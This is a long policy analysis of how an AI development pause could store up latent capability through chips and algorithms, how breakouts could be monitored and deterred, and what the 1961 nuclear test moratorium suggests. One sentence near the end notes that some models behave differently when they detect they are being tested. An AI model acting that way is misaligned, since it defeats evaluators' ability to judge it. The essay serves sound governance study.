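A widely used estimate, based on hundreds of past language models, is that developers needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

They trained small versions of the *Transformer*, the design behind today's language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same level of error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Moving from an LSTM, a standard design before 2017, to a Transformer with all the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published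 estimates for inventions the team did not test, such as better training data, brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scale. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and compared how quickly each improved with compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 suggests that switching from LSTMs to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A later correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gain that the team could reconstruct.

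The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows. Suppose a model's avoidable error falls as *C*^(−*a*) under the old design and as *C*^(−*b*) under the new one, where *C* is training compute and *b* is larger than *a*. The new design then needs less compute to reach the same error, by a factor that grows as *C*^(1−*a*/*b*). If *a* is two-thirds of *b*, a thousandfold increase in compute makes that factor ten times larger.

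*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two formulas that show why this matters for a pause. In the usual formula, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. In an extreme alternative, it is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose *A* and *T* are both 100 when a pause freezes *T*. Researchers raise *A* to 1,000 during the pause, and *T* rises to 1,000 afterwards.

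| Formula | Capability at the start | At the end of the pause | After the release | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AT* | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| min(*A*, *T*) × *T* | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times |

Under the usual formula, capability still rises during a cap on training compute, because methods improve while training runs stay the same size. Under the alternative, capability doesn't rise at all during the cap, and the jump when it ends is ten times larger. A cap may therefore store more capability the more effectively it limits progress.

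Real progress lies somewhere between the two formulas, and estimates of its speed vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach's findings as progress of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the frontier, and they cite another estimate of 10 times a year for the whole development process. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Over a two-year pause, the total gain would be 2.3 times at a rate of 1.5 times a year, 100 times at a rate of 10, and 3,600 times at a rate of 60. At the faster rates, a government would have to keep lowering its compute threshold to hold capability steady.

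Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, to models thousands of times larger. Their total depends heavily on how fast LSTMs improve with compute, and it covers progress only up to 2023, before developers got large gains from letting models reason at length. They also found that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. One series of increasingly large models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. For a pause, the sensible baseline is the best methods in use on the day it begins, which could make the stored progress look much smaller.

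### What researchers could find under a cap

A method that helps only at large scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful that compute limits would slow discovery. He listed 36 innovations behind two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used by the experiments in each original paper. Researchers limited to eight H100s, a common type of AI chip, could still have developed about half of the innovations, as could researchers limited to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any operations because they made an existing calculation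 more efficient, although some of these needed many chips to test.

Barnett counts every innovation equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that one or two produced most of the gain. But the most valuable one, the Transformer, easily passes his hardware test, since its inventors used a single machine with about a hundredth of the capacity of eight H100s. They could not have used that machine to measure how valuable the design would be at the scale of 2023. An invention like that could appear during a pause, and developers might learn its full value only after the cap was lifted.

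Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and later checks at larger scale. The number of computing operations behind a typical innovation has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and if the trends continue, half of the innovations of 2028 will need more than about 1,000 H100s. A cap on computing power that would hardly have slowed researchers in 2018 could slow them considerably by 2028.

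### Whether ingenuity can replace experiments

If researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by planning them better, methods could keep improving with few chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence of this in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A lab can readily replace one input with the other if σ is above 1, but the scarcer input holds back the research if σ is below 1.

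Using 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, at 2.58, which implies easy substitution. When they measured compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could pay for, σ was about zero. The estimates differ because an operation had become much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models had grown so much that an experiment at their scale had become more expensive. The same purchases can therefore look like a lab replacing people with chips or a lab that needs both in fixed proportion. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which description is right.

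The data can't settle the question either, because every lab's research compute was assumed to be always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024 and only 10% on final training runs. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect the results, but if the ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

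In the version with σ near zero, progress depends on how many frontier-sized experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the size of a frontier training run. Both normally grow, but a cap on training runs would hold the frontier size fixed while labs kept adding chips for research. If research compute grew tenfold, a lab could run ten times as many experiments at that size, so a pause might be an unusually productive time for improving methods. Once the cap ended and training runs grew tenfold, the number of possible experiments would fall back to its original level. Methods tested thoroughly at the old size during the pause would have had little testing at the new one.

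### If compute for experiments stops growing too

A stricter pause would also limit the compute for research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer a way to estimate the effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a person would need. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

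In their model, the horizon depends on algorithms multiplied by training compute, and algorithms improve at the rate

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β)*E*^λ,

where *E* is compute for experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithms is λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Halving the growth rate of all research and training compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

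To check part of this, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which differ in training compute but hardly in method. On logarithmic scales, one shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation with compute in 30 data points, though the largest models did slightly worse than it predicted. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, to forecast progress. In that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years.

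Their equation can also be used to estimate how much algorithms would improve if compute for experiments stopped growing. If λ and β are both 1, for example, and algorithms and compute had each been tripling every year, algorithms would then improve by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. They would be 2.1 times as good after one year and 3.2 times as good after two, compared with nine times as good after two years if compute had kept growing. A two-year freeze on research compute would leave algorithms about a third as good as they would otherwise have been, and a cut would leave them worse still.

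This result assumes that experiments are the bottleneck on progress. The model does not account for AI systems that speed up research through more reasoning without more experiments, and its predictions would fail if such systems became good enough.

### Chinese developers under chip controls

US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China give some idea of what researchers do when compute is scarce. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open models when it appeared. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, training it took roughly 10²⁴ operations, which companies could manage on rented chips. By Barnett's figures, developers used 10 to 100 times as many operations to train the frontier models of 2025.

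DeepSeek built a strong model with little compute partly by using methods that others had found and published. Barnett lists 17 innovations in the model, five of which DeepSeek developed. The true share may be even lower, because developers are more likely to cite their own work.

Barnett concludes that export controls probably won't slow algorithmic progress in China, where researchers already have enough chips for most of that work. But Gundlach's findings suggest that a lab with less compute gains less from the same invention. Such a lab has an algorithmic overhang, meaning methods it cannot fully exploit. If its chip supply suddenly grew, its models should improve more than they would have with the same chips and older methods.

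Such an improvement would be hard to interpret, however, because the developer would also have kept learning from frontier developers abroad. Chip controls resemble a pause in which one country slows down while another carries on. In a worldwide pause there would be no faster country to copy, so the Chinese record probably overstates how much latent capability would accumulate. Chip controls may also make copying harder. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) mentions that frontier companies can keep methods secret, or develop ones that work only with their own data and hardware.

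Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that Chinese companies use most of their research and development compute for experiments and only a small part for final training runs, as OpenAI does. A company short of chips could run fewer experiments and use the freed compute for a larger final run. These companies still experiment heavily, which is modest evidence that ingenuity is a poor replacement for experiments.

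### Turning idle chips into researchers

During a pause, a lab could use spare chips to run existing AI systems as researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest study of how much such systems already contribute. METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

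Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate of the speed-up as a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Including other developers' models lowers the factor to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these judgements.

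Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute accounts for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling the pace takes either about 3.5 times as much labour with the same compute or twice as much of both. The disagreement matters for the design of a pause. If AI labour needs matching compute for experiments, limits on research compute would also restrain automated research. If it needs less, a lab could make more progress by moving chips from serving customers to running AI researchers.

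In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. It expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Two months later it published success rates, which are summarised in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. A pause would leave fewer large training runs to check, and a lab that wanted to run huge numbers of AI researchers would depend heavily on good inference code.

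OpenAI has nevertheless been moving compute into this kind of work quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July statement that the share of research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't say what the initial share was.

More chips can't multiply research without limit while people still have to do part of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the ceiling that research capacity approaches when compute is unlimited:

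*L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

Here *L* is human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0.5, unlimited chips give four times the research capacity of the people alone. If it can do 90%, they give 100 times as much. When σ is close to zero, these multiples fall to 2 and 10. A ban on better models would slow the growth of α, and therefore of the ceiling on research capacity, however many chips accumulated.

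A ban would also interrupt the feedback loop that people fear most, in which better algorithms produce better models, which find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop could accelerate progress without more people or chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, and the best available Claude models had risen 16 points since early 2025. That is 9% a point, and the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but the effect of each point seems to be growing.

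During a ban on better models, new algorithms could accumulate without producing better AI researchers, so the feedback loop would not run even if it were strong enough to sustain itself. It would restart when the ban ended, with more algorithms and more chips. None of the slower paths after a halt allows for this. A regulator would want to know beforehand whether the loop had become self-sustaining, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

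### How many chips would arrive

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At this rate, it would grow by a factor of 1.8 during a six-month pause and 11 during a two-year one. Large projects take so long, by Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, that much of the early growth would come from decisions made before the pause began.

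| Way to get more compute | Scale of investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

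A data centre that opened a year into a pause would probably have been under construction when the pause began. Even if investors lost interest on the first day, capacity could keep growing for a year or more, unless companies cancelled orders or abandoned half-built sites. Chips would therefore accumulate during a six-month pause almost regardless of what investors thought of it. Their opinion would matter much more in a pause of several years. Because construction takes time, a factory that nobody started during such a pause could not supply chips soon after it ended.

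The times in the table are typical, but some companies have built faster, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI nevertheless expected growth to slow even without a pause, because each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait. It calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend implied. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition also led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

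### How quickly they could be used for training

Labs can also make a training run larger by using chips that normally run experiments. If final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, the company could have made one ten times larger by stopping all its experiments for the length of the run. Two years of compute growth at 3.3 times a year would raise the possible increase to about 110 times, without taking any chips from customers. This is an upper limit, because no lab would stop all its experiments. The first factor of ten doesn't depend on a pause, since labs can move compute from experiments to training at any time. Epoch AI expected them to do so, and thought it would let training runs keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in total compute slowed.

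Moving chips from serving customers to training is harder. Small transfers are easy, since a company can rent a thousand or so extra chips within days. But a large training run normally needs many thousands of chips with fast connections between them, while the chips used to serve customers can be spread over many sites. A lab also has contracts with its customers and needs the revenue. It would probably turn most of its serving capacity over to training only in an emergency, which is more likely in a race than in an orderly restart.

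Better methods for training across distant sites would make serving chips more useful for training. Barnett says progress in such methods could seriously weaken rules that limit the largest training runs. Some related inventions took little computation to develop, so similar ones might well appear during a pause. Stored algorithms could then make stored chips usable, and the two overhangs together would have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

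### Who would pay for them

Growing revenue is the best reason to expect chip purchases to continue, because it pays for more compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Customers might also keep finding uses for existing models for years. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not yet affected their firm's productivity or employment, but on average they expected gains over the next three years.

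However, much of that revenue growth came while models were rapidly improving, and a ban would stop that improvement. Todd also notes that open models already push prices down. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper ones would catch up, and the leading companies would find it harder to charge enough to pay for new data centres.

Labs depend on investors as well as customers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors provide most of the money labs spend, and that they are paying for expected future models more than for present revenue. According to Epoch AI, such investors fund one increase in scale, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. During a pause there would be no new product to judge, so a cautious investor might withhold further funding even if existing services were profitable.

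Both views can be right at different times. Chips already on order would arrive in the first year, and revenue from existing models could pay to run them. After that, purchases would depend increasingly on whether investors expected the pause to end. An announced end date would encourage them to invest in advance, so more chips could accumulate during a pause with a fixed end date than during an indefinite one of the same length.

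### What each rule would store

Of the rules in the table, a cap on the largest training runs would build up the most latent capability, because labs could still improve their algorithms and buy chips, and would be barred only from combining them in the largest runs. Each of the other rules slows at least one of these two inputs.

| Rule | Chips | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Accumulate as long as customers and investors pay | Methods that work at small scale come into use during the pause; the value of those that need scale accumulates |
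| Cap on all compute for research and training | Accumulate, mostly in serving customers | Improve more slowly, perhaps to a third of the normal level after two years |
| Ban on AI research, while existing models stay in service | Accumulate at first, then depend on demand for ageing models | Little accumulates except untested ideas |
| Ban on releasing new models, while training continues | Slow down once investors see no new products | Labs use them at once in models they can't release |

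Under the last rule, the labs would accumulate finished models that they could release in a day. None of the four rules caps how many chips can be made or bought, so none directly limits the supply of chips.

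## Detecting and answering a breakout from an AI pause

The first party to combine the chips and methods accumulated during a pause would gain the most from them. Its rivals could respond only if they noticed in time and were ready to restart.

### What preparation would consist of

A government or company planning to resume training before the others would need many connected chips, good methods, training data and a team able to use them. An AI company already has most of these. It keeps its chips if the pause allows it to serve customers, and its researchers if the pause allows it to study safety. Much of the preparation would therefore be keeping these resources or moving them from one use to another.

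| Preparation | Traces it leaves | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping large clusters of chips available | Buildings, cooling equipment, power use, sales records | Serving customers |
| Testing methods at small scale | Code and experiment logs inside the lab, hardly anything outside | Safety research |
| Testing methods at large scale | Long, heavy use of many chips | Permitted training, if the rules allow any |
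| Preparing training data | Files and purchase records | Product improvements |
| Getting a team ready | Job moves, payments, messages | Ordinary hiring |

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) writes that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Researchers can develop many methods on eight H100 chips, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Testing a method at large scale takes many more chips and is easier to detect. A party that avoided large tests would have to break out with methods it had never tried at full size, much as weapon designers in 1961 had devices they had never exploded.

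Researchers also leave notes, messages and code that a search could find, and Scher puts the number who matter to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. But evidence from people is becoming less useful as AI systems take over more research, because these systems don't have to be recruited and a project that relied on them would need little besides compute.

### Watching chips, buildings and people

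Most proposals for monitoring a pause combine the same few measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include a register of where chips are, seven include on-site inspectors, and five include protections for whistleblowers.

A chip register would start at the factory. New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Some record-keeping has already begun. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* mentions American rules of January 2026 that require chipmakers to check their customers' identities, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China.

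Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, which proposed Plan A, the US–Chinese deal that Davidson criticised, is more optimistic. It estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which would leave about 300,000 of the same total. Either number would be large enough to matter if one party held the missing chips, though the estimates don't imply that one does. In *additional research for plan a*, the project's team says it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects.

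Inspectors at a known data centre would count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Satellite pictures can help find undeclared sites, mainly because large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this method reliable for sites equivalent to at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts, and much less reliable for smaller ones. This threshold comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

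Counting chips would not reveal what they were used for. During a pause that allowed companies to serve customers, the most important change might be a switch from inference to training on chips inside a registered building. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that a company should be able to prove. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices called network taps record the data that passes between chips. The company commits in advance to a record of its work, and auditors then check random samples on isolated computers. Other proposals add power sensors, or security features built into the chips.

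Embedded evaluators would watch the organisation as well as its machines. Scher models them on the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. At an AI company, they could read research plans, code and experiment logs, and might notice, for example, that a safety team had begun preparing a large training run. Scher also wants reviewers to check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest banned research.

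Whistleblowers could reveal a decision to break out, which no instrument can measure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, with asylum for informants and their families. How well this would work depends on how many people a project involved and how loyal they were (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

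### What is ready now

Methods that rely on people are the most ready to use. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, and interviews and intelligence work have long precedents. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the amount, location and allocation of compute can be verified now or soon.

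Checking the computations themselves is further off. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might build and install monitoring devices outside the chips within months, but that new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues warn that determined states could probably defeat both kinds until much more research is done. The AI Futures Project expects the technology for monitoring data centres under Plan A to take only one or two years to prepare.

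AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown need not wait for any of this. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and could read their messages, code and computer logs. The companies already record most of this for their own use, so inspectors would mainly need permission to see it.

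This disagreement is largely about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, so their system must prove compliance without exposing secrets. Whole-lab inspection exposes nearly everything a company does. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal most of it anyway. That is a fair point about companies but a weaker one about military sites, and resident inspectors can watch only the labs they know about. An agreement signed in the next year or so would have to rely on inspectors, informants and chip records, and would be weakest against undeclared projects.

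IFP, an American think tank, recommends preparing for something stronger by building a fully verifiable data centre, funding verification research and having intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute. These measures would make detection more likely, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen once a breakout is detected.

### The response window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long a country would have to answer a secret breakout, and whether that would be long enough to make an agreement worthwhile. He adds a second country to his model of AI progress. It starts six months behind the leader and advances both by its own research and by copying:

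speed of the follower = own research + δ*G*,

where *G* is the capability gap and δ is the share of it that copying closes each month.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it approaches. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed *a*, it catches up after

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

The AI Futures Project suggested that a follower six months behind would take about 12 months to catch up with a leader that had halted. Gan fits his model to those two figures, which gives a δ of 10.6% and implies that copying initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

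When both countries pause, the gap stays fixed. If the follower then secretly resumes, the leader keeps its lead only if

*D* + ℓ < *T*,

where *D* is the time it takes to detect the breakout, ℓ is the time it takes to respond, and *T* is the follower's catch-up time. The response window is *T* − ℓ, the period in which a discovery is still useful.

Research capacity still doubles every year during the pause. A follower that breaks out after a year faces the same gap as on the first day, but its own research is twice as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, which is less than half each year because copying is no faster. An alarm ten months after a breakout would come in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it, even though the gap between the two countries' best models would be the same.

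### What deterrence costs

Gan then assumes that each country assigns a value of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 1.0 to an open race, 3.2 to breaking out unanswered, and 0.6 to waiting while the other advances. Because a race is better than waiting, a country that discovers a breakout in time will restart its own AI development.

A country that breaks out therefore gains 0.7 if its rival doesn't notice in time, and loses 1.5 if it does. Complying is at least as good if the chance of discovery is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If monitoring would uncover a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence then requires

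*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

With a 12-month window, the required rate is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. A shorter window requires a higher rate.

The countries will also accept only so much monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The required rate reaches that limit when the window is 6.9 months long, which happens at month 18.9 if the response takes no time.

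| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Most each side would pay for | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 | No |

In the example, which assumes a 36-month pause, the countries could still deter a breakout at month 24, but the monitoring would cost them more than they gained from the agreement. Plan A calls for a longer pause of five years.

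Deterrence here means only that a country would expect to lose by attempting a breakout. At the minimum rate of monitoring, a country that tried anyway would escape timely discovery 68% of the time. Even the most monitoring both countries would accept would not give near-certain warning, because the chance of escaping timely discovery would still be 51% at the start of the pause.

The date moves a good deal when Gan changes one condition at a time:

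| Condition | Last month at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Response takes one month | 14.8 |
| Response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

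The agreement with matched safety research commits the follower to as much safety work as the leader and lets inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. He applies the same proportional cut to the risk in the game, which raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes a breakout less tempting and leaves each country more to spend on monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

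If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8, when the game stops applying. After that, less than 4.2 months of the pause remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

A breakout is much harder to deter when the two countries have equal compute. A follower that is six months behind, does all its own research and has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from the first day takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side will pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, at least at first.

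Whole-lab inspection would probably find violations sooner and more cheaply, but it would also show the follower how the leader works. Gan finds that halving the rate of copying lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Inspectors who took the leader's methods home would speed up copying and shorten that time.

### What the dates depend on

Gan's most important assumption is that a temporary lead is decisive. The follower wins the game as soon as it passes the paused leader, but in the underlying model of AI progress it doesn't stay ahead. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes after a year. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. After restarting, the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. The breakout therefore matters only if the follower can use its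 temporary lead, for instance to gain a military advantage.

A breakout by the leader could be more dangerous because no one is ahead of the leader. Gan assumes the follower has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress gives a decisive lead, cooperation fails after month 12.4.

The values in the game are illustrations too, and some have no evidence to support them. The game assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe under restraint and a 40% risk in a race. In Gan's main scenario, a race from the start carries an 80% risk, so a leader that discovered an early breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version where full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the countries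 gain so little from restraint that cooperation fails almost immediately.

Several simplifications in Gan's model probably make the agreement look easier than it would be. The model assumes that every finding is true and public, so there are no false alarms or disputes about evidence. Its cost of monitoring excludes the secrets that monitoring reveals, which may worry governments more than the money. A race between the two countries also remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is possible. But the model leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which could make cooperation easier.

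The catch-up time would shrink more slowly if chip orders fell during a long pause, and would not shrink at all if compute stopped growing. Stored compute shortens the time to respond in every case Gan tries where there is a window. This result is more reliable than the figure of month 18.9, which should not be read as a forecast.

### The two delays in 1961

The Soviet leadership had decided to resume testing by 10 July 1961, and Washington learned of the decision at the end of August, so the detection delay was at least 51 days. The American response took two weeks if we count the first small underground test, or almost eight months if we count the Pacific series.

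In Gan's main example, cooperation would end at about month 17 if the response time were two weeks. A response time of eight months would rule out cooperation from the start, because cooperation would then require the follower to take almost 15 months to catch up, and it takes only 12. How quickly a paused AI developer could restart is unknown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question how long various countries would need to build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. A country could shorten its response time by keeping a training team and a large cluster ready, but its rival's inspectors might reasonably see these as preparation for a breakout. Some proposals rely on a different response, such as destroying the violator's data centres.

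Preparations to break an AI pause would be hard to recognize, as preparations for nuclear tests were. In 1961, American agencies could not tell what work at a test site was for. Inspectors at an AI company with idle chips and an experienced team would face the same problem.

The events of 1961 also suggest that there are delays besides detection and response. During an AI pause, governments would need time to settle arguments about ambiguous evidence. In Gan's example, each extra month before the restart ends cooperation about four months earlier.

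The parallel with nuclear testing fails once the breakout begins. A nuclear test in the atmosphere is easy to detect, whereas a training run produces heat and uses electricity much as other computing does, and the resulting model can stay inside the building. The nearest equivalent to studying bomb debris is to test a rival's models for gains that permitted work can't explain. Scher includes this among his measures, but it requires access to the model, and some models now behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A secret training run could therefore go undetected until the developer uses the model.

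An AI breakout is in one respect easier to answer than a nuclear one. A test explosion is over before anyone can respond, while a large training run may last for months, so inspectors could find it while a government could still act. But a late response would do more harm with AI. In 1961 a tested design took four years to reach the stockpile, whereas a developer can put an AI model to work soon after training ends.

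## Ways to design a pause so that its end is not a jump

A ban on large training runs builds more latent capability the longer it lasts, because new chips and methods keep arriving. Other restrictions build a limited amount. If developers may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research, lifting that rule gives them about nine months of improvements at once, whether it lasted one year or ten. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ in what they let accumulate and in how they handle it when the pause ends.

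### Let chips accumulate within a rival's reach

In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors recommend this course, which they call Plan A, but do not predict it. They put the chance of something like it at 5 to 20%, according to an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

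The two governments would first move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that companies would then train new models under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. From about 2030 the deal would hold back new algorithms, so most progress would come from more compute. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts, and huge numbers of AIs at that level would spend the next few years working on alignment. If they hadn't solved it by 2040, the pause could continue.

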